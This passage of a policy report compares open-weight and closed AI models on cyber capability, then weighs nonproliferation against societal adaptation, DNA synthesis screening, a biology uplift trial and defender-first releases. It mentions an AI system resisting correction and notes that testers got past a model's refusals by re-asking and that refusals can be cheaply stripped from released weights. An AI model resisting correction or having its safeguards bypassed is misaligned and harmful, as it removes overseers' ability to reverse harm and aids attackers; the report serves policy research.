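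AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. The narrowing is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The newer estimate is based on two models, and Commey notes that AISI has published no model-by-model breakdown of the older estimate.

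The lag was longer on the ranges than on the narrow tasks. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, connects this to his suspicion that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. If planning was the problem, a better program around the model might fix it without new training. AISI did not try to optimise the open-weight models, so its figures probably slightly understate what they can do.

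The ranges are also easier to attack than a well-defended company because they have no human defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alert.

Open-weight models were much cheaper to run:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
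| One task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

Cost per task is the fairer comparison, because a cheap run is worth little if the model gets stuck. AISI calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. An attacker also has to pay for staff and find a way into the target. Refusals added almost nothing to the cost. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

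### Why the cyber gap narrowed while the general gap grew

Epoch AI tracks the same kind of lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to hacking. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. A May 2026 update, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. This general gap had widened slightly, while AISI's cyber gap had narrowed.

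The results are compatible. Open-weight models had been further behind in cyber than in general ability, so they had more room to catch up, and the low end of AISI's new range is the same four months that Epoch AI found. Epoch AI also averaged over several months of releases and published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out, whereas AISI picked two leading models and looked for the closest older match to each. A change of one month may also be partly noise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6 with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap Epoch AI is trying to measure.

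A lag in months can also shrink because the frontier speeds up, without open-weight models getting any closer in ability. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete reliably was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a model six to ten months behind can handle tasks 42 to 59 per cent as long as the leader can. At the faster rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks 36 to 55 per cent as long. On this rough calculation, defenders lost preparation time while the leaders kept about the same advantage in ability.

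All these lags measure how long ago a closed model had the ability that an open-weight model has today, so a sudden advance at the frontier does not change them straight away. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, compiled by Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. A defender who wants to know when everyone will have an ability like Fable 5's needs to know how long open-weight models will take to get from 51 to 60, which the 3.4-month lag does not measure.

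### Tests since July 2026

This became a practical problem in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made gains that AISI counts among the largest it has seen. AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those gains. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all came out before the April gains.

If open-weight developers stay four to seven months behind the trend, they will match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Applying the same lag to the model's release date would give early August to early November 2026, but the model was about seven months ahead of the trend. That lead is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. Distillation could bring the date forward, since a follower can learn from the model's outputs without rediscovering how to build it.

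Kimi K3 was the first strong test of these possibilities. AISI had planned to run it on the same 70 tasks once Moonshot published the weights. Before then, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hosted model together. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers fewer tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so it does not update the four-to-seven-month estimate.

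One of the tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model is given a flaw and must turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On another test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5.

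*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much better than GLM-5.2, which had often stopped after an early stage. On Irregular's harder set, FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified successes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weak results on exploits. If that hypothesis is right, distilled models may match a leading model on common tasks long before they match it on the rare ones that worry defenders most.

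The average of 17 steps can understate the danger, because an attacker can try again after failing. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Ten runs are too few to establish the true rate, and failed attempts might alert someone in a defended network. But for a small company with nobody monitoring its network, the model's low reliability offers much less protection than the average suggests. UK AISI and CAISI also report that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

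Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest measurement, from 16 October 2026. GLM-5.3, by then the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, was at a level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was already available in September, so closed models had reached that level by March, before Mythos Preview was announced. The estimated lag is at the upper end of AISI's range from July. The gap may have widened after the April jump, or the difference may come from the tests, since Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well models build exploits and AISI's tasks cover a wider range of skills.

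None of these tests shows an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 across cyber tasks, and open-weight models had not caught up on the hardest exploits. This counts against *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), in which the security writer Tom Uren argued in June that freely available models had already closed the gap with the frontier.

For some less demanding attacks, however, Uren's claim holds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test from 29 October in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish these fixes in the source code before users receive the update, so attackers can use them to find the flaws. The model turned fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with the hardware or a hosting provider can now get this capability,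 regardless of how far open-weight models lag on average on an index.

### From published weights to a working system

A developer can announce a model long before it publishes the weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried about misuse, and the largest version's weights came out 264 days after the announcement. Commey contrasts this with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights came out on the day they were announced. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 immediately and published the weights eleven days later. These five cases show only that the interval varies, because Commey chose them to illustrate different kinds of release.

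Published weights are useful only to someone who can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for it, the specialised chips that run AI models. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek released six smaller distilled models alongside R1, so people with very different hardware could use versions of it from the first day.

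Commey's model treats the requirements within a route differently from the routes themselves. A route needs all of its requirements, so the wait is as long as the slowest one. Someone who wants to run Kimi K3, for example, needs the weights, the chips and the skill to set them up. For a state or a large company, the slowest is probably the release of the weights. Hugging Face was running GLM-5.2 on its own machines in July 2026, within weeks of the model's release, to analyse the break-in. For an individual, the slowest may be getting the chips.

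An individual can rent chips instead of buying them, or pay a company that hosts the model, as AISI did for its tests. A host can monitor its customers, though, and may keep records a criminal would want to avoid. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Moonshot's licence imposes commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to the model. These obligations may reduce the number of legitimate hosts, but they are unlikely to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

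Frontier capabilities reach ordinary home computers later. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming GPU, such as an Nvidia RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024. The Qwen3 model still trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 71 per cent to 75.

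That remains Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer hardware, although it predates the April jump and very large open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Epoch AI also warns that benchmark tuning is more common among small open models, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Nobody has shown that a model on one gaming GPU can complete a long attack such as The Last Ones within a year of the first closed model to do so. A defender could use 6 to 12 months as a cautious assumption for simpler tasks, while expecting criminals who rent servers to have these capabilities sooner.

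### Biology and other domains

AISI tested only cyber capabilities and says its results can't be used to infer the lag in other fields. Epoch AI's figures show how much the lag depends on what a test measures. On Epoch's benchmark of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months in September 2026, nearly twice the average lag Epoch found on its general index in May.

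The window for biology could differ more from the general estimate. A model that writes an exploit can run it and see at once whether it works, so a developer can generate a lot of training data cheaply. A biological experiment may take days or weeks and needs a laboratory, which could slow followers who lack good data. But specialised models such as AlphaFold cost little to train, which could help followers. An index built from coding, mathematics and general knowledge is little help in judging which effect is stronger.

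The last of the five dates also means something different in biology. Running a capable cyber model gives someone most of what they need to attack a poorly defended network, but someone running a capable biological model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The interval between access to the model and the ability to cause harm may therefore be much longer in biology. Measuring it would require tests with people in laboratories as well as comparisons between models. Until such tests exist for current models, the estimate of four to seven months applies only to cyber capabilities.

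## Preparing for a capability or stopping its spread

A government that expects a dangerous AI capability to spread can try to keep it from malicious people, or it can strengthen society's defences before they get it. Toner favours preparation, with short delays to make time for it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep denying terrorists access to the most dangerous capabilities. The two positions are closer than they seem, and both have the problem that some defences take years to build.

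### The adaptation buffer

An adaptation buffer opens when there is a clear forecast that AI will soon have a particular dangerous capability. It closes when that capability is widely available. Its length is therefore

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

The lags in the previous section start when a developer releases the first closed model with the capability, so an early forecast makes the buffer longer than the lag. Suppose researchers can tell in January that models will soon be able to carry out a certain attack. The first such model comes out in July, and someone publishes the weights of an equivalent the following January. The lag is six months and the buffer is twelve. If nobody notices the capability until October, the buffer is only three months.

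Both dates depend on judgement. A test that convinces a company's own researchers may not convince a health ministry, and a state may have access to a capability long before a lone criminal does. Toner considers one of OpenAI's forecasts a clear example. When the company released Deep Research, it reported that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for this ability had already begun and that work on defences should start.

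Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. The first is better forecasting, so that the buffer starts earlier. AI companies can help by running uplift trials, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without a model. The second is limited delay, which makes the buffer end later. Developers already keep their most advanced models private, and open equivalents follow months or years afterwards. Toner wants to preserve that interval. Forecasting doesn't withhold anything from anyone, but it is useful only if somebody acts on the forecast. Delay also keeps useful models from scientists and small businesses, and this harm grows the longer the delay lasts.

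### Why nonproliferation gets harder with time

Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some terrorists would try, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she doesn't think keeping the models from terrorists is the only solution. She thinks it is the wrong aim over any period longer than a couple of years, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling.

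In her thought experiment about uranium, inspectors begin with enrichment plants and end up watching landowners. An AI regime would expand in the same way, from a few laboratories with huge data centres to anyone with a good gaming computer. It would become more invasive because it covered more people's ordinary activities, and less effective because officials would have more chances to miss someone.

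The chance of a failure grows quickly as more actors become able to produce the capability. Suppose each actor has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting it reach a terrorist. The chance that at least one of n actors does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 5 per cent for five actors and 99 per cent for 500. To hold the overall chance at 5 per cent with 500 actors, officials would have to reduce each actor's chance to about 0.01 per cent. Real actors differ in how careful they are, and their failures aren't independent, but supervision would still have to become much stricter to keep the overall risk constant.

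Some people have told Toner that the frontier matters more than any fixed capability, because defenders can always use a newer model than attackers have. For example, a strong biomedical model might help design a vaccine against a virus that someone engineered with an older model. She thinks this will work in some cases and counts it as one part of preparation. But a better model can't do all the work of testing the vaccine, manufacturing it and getting it to people.

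### The case for denying access

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that threats deter states more reliably than they deter terrorists, whose behaviour is harder to predict. They therefore propose deterrence between great powers, but want states to limit terrorists' capabilities, as they have long done with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Rivals have cooperated on this before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure nuclear material and chemical weapons because neither country would have gained if they were stolen.

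The first part of their plan, compute security, would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips' locations against the records. A chip can also work out its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring signal delays from several landmarks, which is enough to tell which country it is in. Its built-in software could shut it down in an unauthorised place, require regular renewal of its permission to run, or block connections to unapproved chips.

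Hendrycks and colleagues justify this focus by citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance. The correlation supports their claim that people with less compute generally get worse models. But it doesn't imply that a given capability will always need the same amount of compute, so it doesn't answer Toner's objection. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect perfect enforcement, and present the chip features as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

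The second part of the plan, information security, protects model weights and research ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues aim only to stop well-funded terrorist groups and employees who might leak weights for ideological reasons. Keeping weights from a superpower could take years of extreme effort, and they think it would drive away many of the researchers American companies depend on. At most of these companies, at least one researcher in ten is a Chinese national. They consider public release potentially far more dangerous than theft by a rival state, because it gives the weights to everyone, including terrorists. They therefore want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

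The third part is safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and interrupt it when its internal activity suggests it is working on a weapon. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

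These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model's weights. A small team that has the weights can cheaply remove the model's refusals, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, and can run it without the developer's filters. If anyone openly releases an equally capable model, the safeguards on the original and the secrecy of its weights therefore no longer contain the capability. Preventing such a release requires control over every developer able to make such a model.

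### What the two sides share

Toner is open to each of these measures having a place in a wider strategy, and she supports short delays. She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want something similar. They would like to delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders time to adapt. Many also expect AI to advance so fast that restrictions would matter only for a short time.

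She suspects that some of them worry at least as much about AI systems taking over, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. Their listeners then hear a proposal for permanent controls on everyone, which leads to bitter arguments between people who might support the same two-year delay.

If nonproliferation only buys time, the remaining disagreement is about when a restriction should end. The proposed ban on publishing the weights of models with virologist-level skill has no end date. A temporary ban could end on a fixed date or when a particular defence is ready, such as reliable screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If the defence is late, officials would have to extend the ban or accept the risk. Toner's argument implies that extensions will become harder to enforce, but it doesn't establish that the defence will be ready in time.

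### Uranium, chips and the cost of control

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case against nonproliferation on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks justify "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order that forbids a company to publish a model because criminals might use it would do all three.

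Nuclear nonproliferation required inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think it was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make or replace. They see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the frontier within months. To maintain control, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say where the restrictions would stop.

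They also point to the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have also been freely available for years and have become standard tools for defenders.

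They do not oppose every delay. They think testing models before release under voluntary agreements could help defenders prepare. But they worry that a government that relies on denying others access may neglect everything else, so that a single breakthrough in cheap training could leave it with no protection. They admit that preparation is hard for the United States because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a few companies is tempting because it can take just one order from the president.

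The best reply is that AI has a physical bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects that governments can count, track and inspect. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that encryption escaped control because it was only code, whereas AI depends on large data centres, enormous investments and the goodwill of governments. A government that controlled the chips and the most advanced software could also use AI to watch other developers, monitor chips and widen its lead. Falling costs would then no longer spread capabilities, because the leader would detect and stop the followers.

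This makes long-term control more plausible for new training runs, which need many chips. It is less convincing for weights already public, because some capable models run on a single chip and nobody can recall the copies. Leicht notes that the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so American controls would need Chinese cooperation or would have to keep foreign models away from users. Even if it worked, a regime that used AI to monitor other people's computing would be as invasive as Toner fears. Leicht expects governments to move toward such controls but doesn't welcome them. He warns that they could put AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or unpredictable political appointees.

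### Reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion

To organise the work of preparing, Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a new capability to its effects into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Measures that change which capabilities exist or who can get them act on development and diffusion. Adaptation acts on the later stages, on the assumption that the capability will spread. They compare this to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that will happen anyway.

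"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" sorts adaptive measures into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, either by denying people something else they need for it or by making punishment more likely. Defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds. Remedy limits the damage after one has succeeded.

One of their cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid or other critical infrastructure:

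| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements between countries to track and prosecute cyberterrorists; better detection of intruders before they strike |
| Defence | AI that finds and repairs flaws; networks through which operators share information about attacks |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation for victims |

In a simple model, the expected harm is

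number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one of these factors, the expected harm falls to an eighth, so no single measure has to work perfectly. Backup power also helps a hospital whether the attacker used a closed model, a stolen one or no AI at all. The drawback is that many organisations have to act, because a frontier developer can change the safeguards on its own model but can't equip hospitals with generators.

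Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle. Society identifies and assesses a risk, looks for and evaluates possible responses, then puts the best ones in place and measures whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to go through this cycle. The cycle can be very slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, but the buffer before an AI capability spreads may last less than a year.

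### Synthetic DNA and other biological defences

Someone who wants to make a virus from its published genetic sequence needs DNA or RNA with that sequence. Laboratories commonly order it from specialised companies, although small benchtop machines can now make it on site. Under screening, suppliers check each order for dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, screening is an avoidance measure because it denies an attacker a necessary material without restricting any AI model. Toner lists it among her examples, along with disease surveillance, stockpiles of protective equipment and better vaccines. She stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert and means the list only as a sketch.

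American rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening have developed slowly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first government guidance, which was voluntary, to 2010. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a later change that made using suppliers that screen a condition of federal funding for life-sciences research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that it was still unclear whether a new framework existed.

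| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The government issues voluntary guidance |
| 2017 | The industry updates its own standards |
| 2023 | The government revises its guidance |
| April 2024 | The White House makes screening a condition of federal research funding |
| May 2025 | A new executive order requires a replacement within 90 days |
| November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement |
| October 2027 | The replacement takes full effect |

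NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy of 5 November 2026 that requires researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that such a program has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

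The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that serves only them can ignore it. Bills in both houses of Congress could close this gap. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the Senate version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in the term that begins in January 2027, and to give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, binding rules for the whole American market might not exist until 2028.

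王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, reports several experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money it needs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. The policy also doesn't apply outside the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about its influence abroad, because foreign suppliers that want to sell to American customers may adopt the same standards. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures.

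A buffer of a few months would have been too short for any of this. A seven-month buffer that opened in May 2025 would have closed in December 2025, 11 months before the White House issued the policy and 22 months before it takes full effect. The policy's 340-day phase-in alone is longer than seven months. The funder Sentinel Bio is working on a longer timescale still, aiming for over 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

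Part of this delay was political rather than technical. Officials missed their own deadline by 15 months, and a determined government could have moved faster. The seven-month estimate is also based on cyber capabilities, whereas a biological attack requires materials and skills, which may give defenders more time. But screening still took years even though it was well understood and had industry support.

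The other measures on Toner's list have no single date on which they are ready, which makes them harder to compare with a buffer:

- **Vaccines.** The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and they drew on years of earlier research. Toner suggests work on vaccines and antivirals that protect against many pathogens, and on factories that can increase production quickly. In November 2026 Gronvall was still calling for more resources for vaccine development and hospital preparedness.
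- **Protective equipment.** A government can buy masks and other equipment before it knows which pathogen to expect. A purchase might fit into a buffer of months if manufacturers have spare capacity. Stocks expire, though, so the protection lasts only as long as someone pays to replace them.
- **Disease surveillance.** Laboratories can look for unusual pathogens in samples from patients or wastewater. Adding sites to an existing network is quicker than building a new one, and an early warning helps only if health services can respond to it.

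If a measure takes longer to put in place than the buffer lasts, work on it has to start before a clear forecast exists. Starting early is easier to justify for defences that are useful anyway, such as surveillance, masks and broad vaccines. These protect people from natural epidemics as well as engineered ones, so the money isn't wasted if the forecast is wrong.

### A randomised trial with novices

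Whether the biological buffer has opened depends on how much AI helps people in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests.

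The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen. They gave participants goals but no instructions, so participants had to find a method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

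Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but there were too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times it.

Other results suggest some benefit. In the group with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the control group, and they did so about six days earlier. The group with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 separate steps in the tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

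The models were least useful where participants needed exact technical answers. They often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, also found frequent incorrect advice. Wrong advice was therefore an obstacle, along with a lack of hands-on skill. Developers can reduce wrong answers by training better models, so the first obstacle may shrink with each generation.

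These results don't show whether the buffer has opened, because it opens when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be well before anyone can demonstrate it. The trial does suggest that OpenAI's warning, which rested on its own tests, came before models could give most novices decisive help in a laboratory. That is consistent with either an early warning or a false alarm, and only a similar trial with newer models could distinguish the two.

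The trial's mid-2025 models are also no longer at the frontier. On general benchmarks, open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months, so many people can probably now get help of roughly the quality the participants had, without safeguards. The trial therefore offers some reassurance about older capabilities that have already spread, but little about the best models of late 2026. A health ministry that waited for proof with those models could use up most of the buffer before their capabilities spread.

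### When preparation may not be enough

Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail. If AI advances very quickly, society might face several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between states, and she writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" in that case. Even a single threat could come too fast. Researchers might find a technique that suddenly makes models that are already publicly available much better at hacking. That capability would then be widely available almost as soon as anyone could forecast it, leaving no buffer to prepare. Or the operators of critical infrastructure might find it too hard to change their security practices in time.

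Preparing for several threats at once would also draw on the same people. NIST, for example, has to write the standards for DNA screening, verify the programs and test the suppliers, with no guarantee of funding. If an AI-driven wave of cyberattacks began at the same time, responding to it might take some of the same money and staff. When two buffers overlap, their lengths can't simply be added together, and each may allow less preparation than it would alone.

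Her argument doesn't cover the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Societies have long experience of adapting to new tools that make criminals and terrorists more powerful, but none of adapting to machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help there. She is therefore open to controls on the frontier itself, such as limits on who can assemble the largest computing clusters.

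Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one gradual form of this risk, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Regulators could limit automation where mistakes would be severe, require people to review important decisions, and remove systems that make harmful ones. These measures depend on people still being able to recognise and reverse harmful decisions. An AI system that resisted correction could take away both abilities, and preparing for human misuse would not restore them.

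## Giving defenders access first

A developer can use a short adaptation buffer to give selected defenders its new model before that model, or an equivalent, is widely available. In such a defender-first release, defenders can look for weaknesses with the same tool that attackers will have later. This helps only if defenders find a weakness, somebody writes a fix, and users install it in time.

### The condition for a head start

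Commey states the condition in terms of three periods, all counted from the day the selected defenders receive the model. T_P is the time until their protection is in place, T_S is the time until an adversary has an adequate substitute, and τ is the time until the developer releases the model to everyone. The defenders have a real head start if

T_P < min(T_S, τ)

so their protection must be working before the adversary gets a substitute and before the public release.

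As with the routes to a capability, Commey gives each side a constant rate per year: λ for the adversary's search for a substitute and μ for the defenders' work, which therefore takes 1/μ years on average. The probability P that the defenders finish in time is

P = μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the defenders' chance of beating the adversary if the developer never releases the model. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished by the release date.

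In one of Commey's examples, the defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), the adversary needs three months (λ = 4), and the developer waits one year before the public release (τ = 1). The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the part in brackets is 0.989, so P is 0.11. A longer wait would barely help, because P can't rise above 0.111 even if the developer never releases the model.

With a slower adversary the defenders have a better chance, but they still have to work quickly. Suppose the adversary needs six months on average (λ = 2) and the public release comes after six months (τ = 0.5). For even odds, the defenders need a μ of about 2.5 a year, which means finishing in 4.7 months on average. Starting from those even odds, the formula shows how much different improvements would help:

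| Change | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The developer waits a year instead of six months | 55% |
| The adversary needs twice as long | 59% |
| The defenders work twice as fast | 70% |

The formula describes one typical defender. If many defenders work at the same speed, P is also the expected share that finish in time. The formula leaves out fixes that don't work, recipients who leak the model and differences in speed between organisations. Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested patches and the open-source components they cover, because defenders may gain very little protection in a twelve-month window.

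### Whom withholding delays

A restricted release also keeps the model from every defender the developer did not select. Commey argues that this can delay defenders more than the capable adversaries it is meant to slow. A state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal the model, distil it or buy resold access, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software usually cannot.

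In the baseline example, capable adversaries get a substitute for the restricted model at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year of restriction, an adversary has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. An immediate public release would raise both to 100 per cent, adding 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. If both can use the model equally well, a release adds more for the group that would otherwise have waited longer.

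A public release can still be the worse policy. It gives almost the full capability to opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money and no other way to get it. Adversaries may also be slower than defenders to gain access without a release. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, a release adds 82 points to the adversary's access and 22 to the defender's. And if a model is more useful for attack than for defence, a release can do more harm than good even when the adversary gains less access from it than the defender does.

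Commey chose all these rates to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured them. He also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, a defender-first window followed by release in 31.3 per cent, permanent controlled access in 18.3 per cent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. But the share for controlled access fell to 7.7 per cent when he narrowed the ranges of assumed values and rose to 32.3 per cent when he widened them. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of which policy is likely to be best in practice.

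The model is more useful as a list of what to measure, particularly because developers are not neutral judges. Controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it gives defenders a head start. Releasing weights can also benefit a company, for example by making a competitor's product less valuable, while misuse harms other people.

### Project Glasswing

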